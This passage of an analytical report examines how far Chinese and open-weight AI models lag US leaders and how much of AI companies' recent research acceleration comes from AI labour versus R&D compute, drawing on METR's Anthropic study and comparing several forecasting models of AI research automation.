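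Kimi K3.1 Pro's pretraining probably took a lot of compute too. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the model has 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did Qwen3, pretraining took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations, so a typical Claude model may have used less than five times the compute of a Chinese flagship, even though the gap in chips between the United States and China is about sevenfold.

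### Models held back from the public

Most published lags are counted from the day the leader releases a model, but the leader may have had it for months by then. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April. Fable 5, which has an ECI score similar to Mythos Preview's, reached the public on 9 June. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5's level 175 days later. Ergo's lag would be 238 days if counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, and 280 days, or about nine months, if counted from its first internal use. This assumes that Mythos Preview would also have scored at least as high as Ergo on the Progress Index, and that the version employees first used was as strong as the one Anthropic announced.

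Followers have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks US companies hold theirs back for longer, partly because they do more safety testing. Open-weight lags also depend on which release date is used. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its own service on 23 October, 12 days before it released the weights, so the model's lag was 52 days by the first date and 64 by the second.

### Public tests and private ones

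CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the measured lag depends on the choice of tests. On the results DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On the nine benchmarks CAISI had picked before seeing the results, the lag was about eight months.

| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
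| SWE-Bench Verified (public software tasks) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (private software tasks) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

The two software tests offer the most telling comparison. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public test and by 16 on the private one, PortBench. This difference would be expected if DeepSeek had tuned its model to well-known benchmarks. But PortBench also involves a different task, rewriting a tool in another programming language, and V4 Pro may be worse at that. Across all of CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4 Pro's.

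Epoch AI also says that its four-month figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Kimi K3's results were similarly uneven. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported, 24 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested cyber skills. K3 came first in front-end coding, but The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where some US models came close to 90%.

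The gap was also wide in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. K3 took full control of the target in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the best models did so in 20. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) puts the best open models four to seven months behind in hacking, close to Epoch AI's later estimate. Future lags in hacking will be harder to interpret because Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing its weights.

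A model's score and its gap to the leader can change within weeks, even on the same index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index at launch, 3 points behind the leader. Six weeks later, EconoTimes reported a score of 46 to 47 and a gap of 11 to 12 points. New closed models could have widened the gap, but not lowered Kimi's own score. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in this index between versions, so Raschka used the Progress Index to compare models over time.

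On private or unfamiliar tests, competitors usually trail the leaders by six to eight months, compared with two or three months in the comparisons that were most favorable to them. The longer range is a better guide to general ability and is close to the lag we would expect from the compute gap if software improves 10× a year.

### What a lag implies about compute

A short lag is poor evidence that the leader didn't need its compute. The leader uses most of its R&D compute for experiments, many of which fail, and a follower who learns which methods worked can skip many of those experiments. If the leader's compute stopped growing, followers might soon have fewer new methods to copy, and the lag could disappear while progress slowed for everyone.

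A long lag is also ambiguous, because the follower may be short of chips or the leader may have kept its methods and data secret. A chip shortage is plausible for Moonshot, since Stewart puts its revenue at about $1 billion a year and Anthropic's at $65 billion.

The size of the ECI gap is more informative. GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 give a rough upper limit of 12 points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At that rate, a company with a seventh of the leader's compute and equally good methods would score up to 10 points lower. The measured gap between open and closed models is 8 points, so a shortage of compute could account for all of it. If it does, the followers' methods are already about as good as the leaders', and they trail mainly because they have less compute. The figures are too rough to rule out that more compute adds fewer points and that worse methods explain the rest of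 the gap.

A change in chip supply would be a better test, and one may be under way. EconoTimes reports that US limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 from November into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to twelve or more. Slower releases alone would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag. If its next models are also further behind at release, while Chinese researchers keep publishing good methods, that would be strong evidence that compute determines who keeps up.

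## Studies inside AI companies

Research at the leading AI companies may have sped up since late 2025 for two reasons. The companies have more R&D compute, so they can run more experiments, and AI agents have taken over much of the coding and some other work. If agents are the cause, progress might stay fast even if the companies added no more chips. If the extra experiments are the cause, compute still drives progress, through research as well as larger training runs. Separating the two effects requires company records, and in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each disclosed some of theirs.

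### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed study is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

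The 1.9-fold acceleration mentioned earlier means that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. dprkay estimates the recent rate at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before. METR also had scores for models that Anthropic never released, and these make a lasting change of pace more plausible than a single jump. Mowshowitz notes that including the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

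The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the error in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

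METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. METR's reasons for the 80% figure are redacted, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. Of the eleven researchers METR quoted, two mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor, and a third favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

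If the 80% is a share of the logarithm of the speed-up, AI multiplied the pace of progress by 1.67 and everything else by 1.14, for a combined factor of 1.9.

### Tadepalli's reply

R&D compute covers experiments as well as training, so it could still explain progress that training compute does not. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more R&D compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Counting that compute separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

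The argument uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

speed of software progress = k × L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, whether human or AI, C is R&D compute, and k is a constant. Doubling labour alone makes progress 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast, and doubling compute alone makes it 2^0.45 = 1.37 times as fast. Doubling both doubles the pace. To double the pace by increasing only one input, a company would need 3.5 times as much labour or 4.7 times as much compute.

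Labour here means the speed at which people work. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain means that AI helps the company as much as if every employee did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Hiring four times as many people would usually achieve less, because they have to coordinate and some work can't be split up.

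The same equation implies that compute would grow in step with labour. One more unit of compute adds progress in proportion to (L/C)^0.55, so if AI doubles L, each additional chip adds 46% more progress than before. If the price of chips stays constant, buying more is worthwhile until C has doubled too. So if AI makes researchers K times as productive, the company ends up with K times the compute and makes progress K times as fast. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55% of that speed-up and compute for 45%.

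Applying this to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for the added compute, leaving 20% for other causes. AI's factor of 1.67 is the product of 1.33 from labour and 1.26 from compute. If Anthropic had kept its R&D compute on the old path, it would have progressed at about 1.5 times the old pace instead of 1.9 times.

The 80% and the 44% can therefore both be right. On Tadepalli's assumptions, Anthropic would not have added the compute without AI, so taking AI away would remove both parts. Keeping AI but holding back the added compute would remove only the part due to compute. Tadepalli's split is more useful for judging how much progress depends on compute, because it estimates how much progress would be lost if R&D compute were limited.

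The distinction also affects Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one of the policy's thresholds, which is met when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI helped much, and AI, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. The case for that is much weaker if compute bought in response to AI counts as growth in compute.

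### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

The table shows AI's share of the total acceleration for different labour exponents. In the table, METR's 80% represents the combined effect of AI and any compute that Anthropic added because of AI. In the middle column, compute grows half as much as labour on a log scale, so it doubles when AI quadruples labour.

| Labour exponent | Compute grows in step with AI labour | Compute grows half as much | Compute stays on its old path |
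|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 32% | 46% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 53% | 80% |
| 0.55 | 44% | 57% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 72% | 76% | 80% |

If compute grows fully in step, AI's share is more than half only when the labour exponent is above 0.625, but if compute grows half as much, an exponent of 0.55 is enough. So the claim that AI's share is below half depends as much on how Anthropic responded as on the exponents.

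Spending gives a rough guide to the exponents, because in this model a company that divides its budget well spends on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, says the post cites Epoch AI estimates in which staff cost less than R&D compute. That would put the labour exponent below a half and strengthen the case for compute. But Epoch AI could not separate staff costs from Anthropic's other spending, so nobody outside Anthropic can do this check for the company. Agents also blur the split between labour and compute, because the equation counts their work as labour while their cost appears in the compute bill.

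The price of additional compute also matters. Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and paying customers, and each additional chip may cost more than the last. According to Barlark, AI would get 80% of the credit only if the marginal cost rose about 2.5-fold each time compute doubled. Greenblatt's equation gives the same result for the credit that AI shares with compute, because Anthropic would then make less than a third of the adjustment it would make at a constant price. Such a steep rise seems unlikely over a whole year, but a company short of chips could face one nearly as steep for a few months.

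A bigger gap in the argument is that R&D compute was already growing quickly before October 2025. Cotra points out that this growth, along with hiring, kept progress steady while new ideas became harder to find, so only growth above the old trend can explain a faster pace. Suppose Anthropic's R&D compute used to triple every year and grew sixfold in the past year. The extra doubling would make progress 1.37 times as fast, and labour would have to be about 1.8 times as productive to make progress 1.9 times as fast overall. If compute had tripled again, labour would have to be 3.2 times as productive.

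Tadepalli reasonably infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and some of the interviews support this inference. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now try far more ideas. More experiments usually need more compute, unless each one gets smaller. But we can't tell from an incentive how much compute Anthropic added.

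### How much faster the researchers work

If Anthropic's R&D compute stayed on trend, AI must have made its researchers many times faster, according to Cotra's calculation. If software and training compute each contribute half of progress and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. With equal exponents for labour and R&D compute, researchers then have to work four to nine times as fast, because the software speedup has to be squared. Ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so the speedup needed by now may be about tenfold.

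In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar number, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, got a much lower figure from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and AI helps with nothing else, their output rises to 8^0.5, or 2.83, times what it was. The result hardly changes if coding and other work are closer substitutes or need each other more. If other work is the bottleneck, researchers must be coding more than eight times as fast to produce eight times as much code, which frees time for the other work. If coding can replace other work, they spend more of their day coding,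 so a smaller gain in coding speed explains the same increase in code.

Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, but its weak point is the code it relies on. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they were allowed to use AI. If about half of the new code at Anthropic is such padding, and AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. People may also write programs that they wouldn't have bothered with before.

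This lower figure fits METR's result better if R&D compute also grew. On Cotra's assumptions, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive make software progress 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. If compute also rose to 2.5 times its old trend, software would improve 2.5 times as fast and overall progress would be 1.75 times as fast, close to METR's 1.9. The comparison is loose, because Kwa's figure covers only coding in the spring and AI had improved by October. But it does show that a doubled pace of progress doesn't by itself prove that researchers became ten times as productive.

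There are good reasons to discount staff's estimates of their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had actually made them about 20% slower. Models are far better now, but staff could still make the same kind of error. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

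### OpenAI's count of finished tasks

OpenAI published its own measurements on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, its agents finished without help about 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of tasks that involved code for serving models, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

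A completion rate can be converted into a rough speed-up. If a researcher's whole job consisted of such tasks and delegating took no time, agents would do 46% of the work and the researcher would get through it 1.85 times as fast. With R&D compute unchanged, Greenblatt's equation turns this into progress 1.4 times as fast. If checking each attempt took a tenth of the time the task would have taken, the two figures would drop to 1.56 and 1.28. The real speed-up may be lower, because researchers presumably keep the tasks they expect agents to fail. It may also be higher, because the calculation leaves out work that agents do and that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

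An earlier OpenAI figure is even harder to interpret. In September the company reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this measures how long agents run, in eight-hour blocks, and not the quality of their work. A day an agent spends on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as a day that produces a discovery.

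OpenAI's spending on agents also shows how hard it is to separate AI labour from compute. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users used $23,000. Over 230 working days, the median comes to about $550,000 a year. OpenAI's actual cost is probably much lower, but a company with fixed compute would still have to divide that compute between running agents and testing the agents' ideas.

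### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

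This is useful evidence against using the share of code that AI writes to measure research speed. It is also an example of a company crediting compute for an unusually strong model. But Google did not show how much of Argon's gain came from compute and how much from the other investment, so the only support for that claim is Google's own statement.

By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The remark included no figure, so it can't overturn the October report. The two may be compatible. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep its index on a straight line, and the index alone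 would not show that help.

The contrast with Anthropic is still hard to explain by AI tools alone, since both companies use them heavily. Something specific to each company probably matters, as with the trend breaks on the public ECI, which came at different times for different companies. It could be better agents, a backlog of good ideas or a larger share of chips for experiments.

### What outside reviewers could and could not check

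Companies have reason to overstate their progress in these reports, because fast progress attracts investors, but also to understate it, because slow progress calms regulators and avoids triggering their own safety rules. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

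Readers would not have learned this from Anthropic alone, which is the best argument for outside review. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is a nonprofit funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it access and free tokens. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not trying to confirm a view it already held.

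METR still depended on Anthropic, which could decline its requests and redact its report. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between improving capabilities and safety. This matters more for the dispute with Tadepalli, because the check might have shown how much compute went to capabilities research. METR's finding on the pace of progress therefore deserves more confidence than its 80% figure, a judgment call that readers cannot test.

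### Records that would separate the two causes

The most useful record would be the company's monthly R&D compute since early 2024, split between experiments, final training runs and agents. If the compute used for experiments rose no faster after October 2025 than before, Tadepalli's explanation would fail. The company would also have to publish the number of researchers, because gains from AI and gains from hiring look the same in the equation.

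A count of experiments and their average size would also help, because two different changes would both look like faster research from outside. If AI lets a team run four times as many experiments on the same chips, each one must use a quarter of the compute on average. If the experiments stay the same size, the company has quadrupled the compute it uses for them.

The measurements Anthropic proposed in September would cover much of what is missing, since they also include the share of R&D that AI performs. Monthly figures going back before October 2025 could show a change of pace, which a single snapshot can't.

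Even complete records would leave some doubt, because AI use and compute have grown together, but an experiment could separate their effects. Kwa notes that developers like working with AI so much that METR could not run a new randomised trial of AI's effect. Compute may be easier to vary, since companies already decide how many chips each team gets. A company could double the compute budgets of randomly chosen teams, leave the other budgets unchanged, and compare how much each group improved training efficiency over the next few months. Greenblatt's equation predicts that the teams with more compute would progress 1.37 times as fast. A much smaller gain would favour METR's view that AI labour accounted for most of the progress, and a larger one would favour Tadepalli's view.

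## Forecasting models and their record

No company has published an experiment like that, so forecasters have to assume how much AI progress depends on compute. They mainly extend a capability trend over time, predict capability from effective compute, or simulate research in which AI does a growing share of the work.

### Extending a trend over time

The simplest method leaves compute out. If the time horizon starts at Y₀ and doubles every d days, then after t days it is

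Y(t) = Y₀ × 2^(t/d)

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, gives an example. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and horizons had been doubling every 218 days. A one-month horizon, about 167 working hours, is roughly eight doublings longer. At that rate, AI should reach it about 4.8 years after o1, in the autumn of 2029.

The formula works only if compute, spending and research staff keep growing as they did before. Its forecasts also depend heavily on the doubling time. Public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours by November 2026. From there, a one-month horizon is 18 months away at the old doubling time of seven months, but less than ten months away at the recent one of 3.6 months.

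### Predicting capability from effective compute

Other forecasters replace the date with effective compute:

log Y = a + γ × log(C × A)

C is training compute, A is the efficiency gained from better software, a is a constant, and γ sets how fast the horizon grows with effective compute.

This approach goes back to Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Scaling experiments normally require training many models, but Ruan fitted scaling laws to about 100 public ones. The difficulty was that a given amount of compute produces better models in some families than in others. Ruan found that a few underlying capabilities could explain most benchmark scores, and that families differed only in how efficiently they turned compute into those capabilities. In a simplified version with one capability, each family f has its own line:

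capability = a_f + b_f × log C

An S-shaped curve then converts capability into a benchmark score. With this method, Ruan could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests. Using a separate line for each model family also avoids some of the bias from pooling companies with different methods. But forecasting a future family still requires guessing how efficient it will be.

Some forecasters now assume that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates γ, the exponent relating time horizon to effective compute, from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The estimate is about 0.454, which means that ten times more effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

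At that rate, going from 27 hours to a working month requires about 55 times more effective compute. If training compute grows 5× a year and software improves 3.5× a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, this will take 17 months, until spring 2028. The seven-month trend gives almost the same date, partly because Whitfill and colleagues derived the 3.5× from the growth of time horizons.

### Simulating research with feedback

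A simulation calculates software progress from the labour and compute that go into research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, has only eight parameters and two main equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency, and S′ is how fast it rises. L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how fast automation spreads as capability grows.

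The feedback comes from f, the share of tasks AI can do. When f is 50%, people concentrate on the other half and finish it twice as fast. When f is 90%, they finish the remaining tenth ten times as fast. Faster research raises S, which raises f.

Suppose that in January 2026 AI could do 37.5% of the tasks, the middle of Kwa's range. With a middle value for the speed of automation, reaching 99% takes about two million times more effective compute. Kwa assumes that compute initially grows 2.6× a year and software 5×, or 13× combined. If those rates held, AI would reach 99% in the autumn of 2031. The full simulation gives a median date in 2032 because compute growth slows after 2029 and ideas get harder to find, which automation only partly offsets. Kwa's compute assumption is cautious. If compute grew 5× a year, as it does for frontier training runs, the constant-rate calculation would give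 mid-2030.

Forecasters disagree much more about the exponents. Kwa gives labour 12% to 35% of the combined exponent. In the middle of that range, going from 50% to 90% automation makes research about 1.4 times as fast, the same gain as from 63% more compute. Greenblatt's equation gives labour 55%, and Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 67% for OpenAI, though these models don't all define labour in the same way. The choice of exponents would matter a great deal if compute stopped growing, but it hardly changes the forecast date in Kwa's simulations, because compute and automated labour both grow quickly in them.

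Kwa would like to test the model on past data but thinks this probably isn't feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

### The AI Futures model and its revisions

The best-known simulation comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its members wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, though their median dates were later.

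AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) first predicts when AI will be able to replace a company's whole coding staff. It extends METR's time horizons to the length its authors think this requires, and converts that length into effective compute. It then simulates how automated coding and better "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, would speed up further progress. Compute remains a limit throughout, because more coding helps less when there are too few chips to run experiments.

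With median settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. About two of those years came from assuming that early automation has a smaller effect. Another came from slower expected growth in compute and staff, and one from counting experimental compute as an input, which the old model had not done. The remaining year came from updates to other parameters.

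The date also depended heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, assumed that it does and expected automated coding in late 2029. With steady doublings and his other settings unchanged, the forecast was 2034.

The forecasts then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon required at 80% reliability from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

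In August 2026 AI Futures Project added a forecasting method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2×, a gain of 1 over working without AI. If that gain doubles every five months, the speed-up will reach 20× in about 21 months, in the spring of 2028. Kokotajlo thinks AI could replace the programmers at that level. Forecasts based on company revenue and on time horizons gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason for more confidence, but it is a fairly weak one because all three forecasts used the same model of effective compute.

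Less than three months later, the group changed its view much more sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that AI had made progress there 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the best human research team working without AI. The date was later when the simulations also had to match a smaller speed-up in May. All the forecasters now expect such a system in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

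A result this unlikely under the model may mean that the model is wrong, in which case the few simulations that matched it are a poor guide to what comes next. The authors looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The 1.7× also depends on METR's 80% estimate. On Tadepalli's split, AI labour alone contributed closer to 1.3×, which is much less surprising.

### What a compute slowdown would do

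Whitfill and colleagues wanted to know how long AI progress would be delayed if compute grew more slowly. They assumed that software progress depends on experimental compute, so that in the long run

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ sets the returns to experiments, and β again sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If a company splits its compute between experiments and training in fixed proportions, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of the company's R&D compute, so halving compute growth on a log scale also halves the horizon's growth rate.

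This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps rapidly improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips. Including human researchers makes little difference. If staff grows 1.6× a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45%.

Whitfill and colleagues based future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, taken from a 2025 press report. In those projections, growth slows from about 2028. Their forecast therefore puts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend predicts. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

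The delays grow if larger models gain less from each increase in compute. The Llama and Qwen results mostly fell along straight lines but levelled off slightly at the top. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

The proportional rule has fit less well since then. Until 2025, OpenAI's R&D compute and its time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. Horizon growth has since reached about 10× a year. Under the rule, compute should have grown nearly as fast, but OpenAI's total compute grew only about 4× a year between 2023 and 2025. The rapid expansion of RL from a small base may explain the difference, and the rule could hold again now that RL is a large part of training. Still, the exception shows that a new way of using compute can speed up progress without faster growth in total compute.

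The table compares how long it would take for the horizon to grow from 27 hours to one month. It uses the figures above and assumes that compute growth falls from 5× to 2.2× a year, which is half as fast on a log scale.

| Method | Compute keeps growing 5× a year | Growth falls to 2.2× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month trend | 18 months | 18 months |
| Effective compute, software still improving 3.5× a year | 17 months | 23 months |
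| Simulation in which software progress depends only on compute | 17 months | 34 months |

When compute grows steadily, the three methods are almost impossible to tell apart, because each doubling takes the same time and formulas based on dates or on compute can fit the past equally well. After a slowdown, their forecasts differ by up to 16 months. A simulation that includes AI labour could give any forecast in this range. It gives 23 months if AI researchers exactly make up for the missing experiments, and if they do more than that, progress could even speed up.

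A slowdown in compute growth would therefore be the most informative test of how much progress depends on compute. It would have to affect experiments as well as final training runs and last a year or more, since models already in development would keep appearing for some months. No leading company has yet gone through such a slowdown.

### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasts of AI time horizons for 2026 were mostly too low. The March 2025 trend, in which horizons doubled every 218 days, implied about 6 hours by November 2026, while METR measured 27 hours on its newer tasks. But the same paper's prediction that AI would do a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours fits what METR later found at Anthropic.

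In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. The latest figure is close to the original forecast, although METR's new tasks are harder.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) revisits arguments that greatly expanded RL could bring an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

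Kokotajlo then made the opposite mistake. In December 2025 he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, because companies would no longer be able to scale up RL so cheaply. The reasoning was sound, and the slowdown could still happen in that period, but time horizons have grown faster since then.

*AI 2027* has had a mixed record. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August the group raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. The scenario's predictions about China's resources were fairly accurate. It gave China 12% of the world's compute and put China's best models about six months behind, and the group later estimated the gap at seven months. But the scenario also expected China to merge its AI companies into one national project by mid-2026, which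 has not happened.

Whether progress is ahead of or behind the scenario depends on the indicator. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the speed-up AI gave Anthropic in November was five months ahead of the scenario. But Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, the scenario's task lengths were more than 110 times those that OpenAI and Google see in their own work.

Forecasts of compute are harder to grade. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that frontier training compute was growing 4× to 5× a year. Its current estimate is 5×, but outsiders still can't check whether the trend held through 2026.

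Long-range forecasts that combined compute with software progress have tended to move earlier. A model that Davidson published in 2023 predicted human-level AI in 2040. AI Futures Project says that compute and algorithms then both improved faster than expected, and that updating the model moved the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. By contrast, a much older forecast was too early. In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010, but in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

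### The disagreement now

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the correction to Chinchilla's formula, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

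Erdil says the main difference is how likely each of them thinks a software-only singularity is. Erdil doubts that AI researchers with a fixed pool of chips, and roughly fixed data apart from synthetic text, could improve software by many orders of magnitude before progress stalled. The most relevant indicator for this view is software progress at fixed compute, but there is very little evidence about it from the frontier. Erdil's estimate has also changed a lot. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil thought AI would take about 30 years to be able to do everything a remote worker can.

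Patel has changed position even faster. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) forecasts that AI will match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said this was at least most of a decade away. Besides METR's finding at Anthropic, Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 of it a day to more than $7,000 over the summer.

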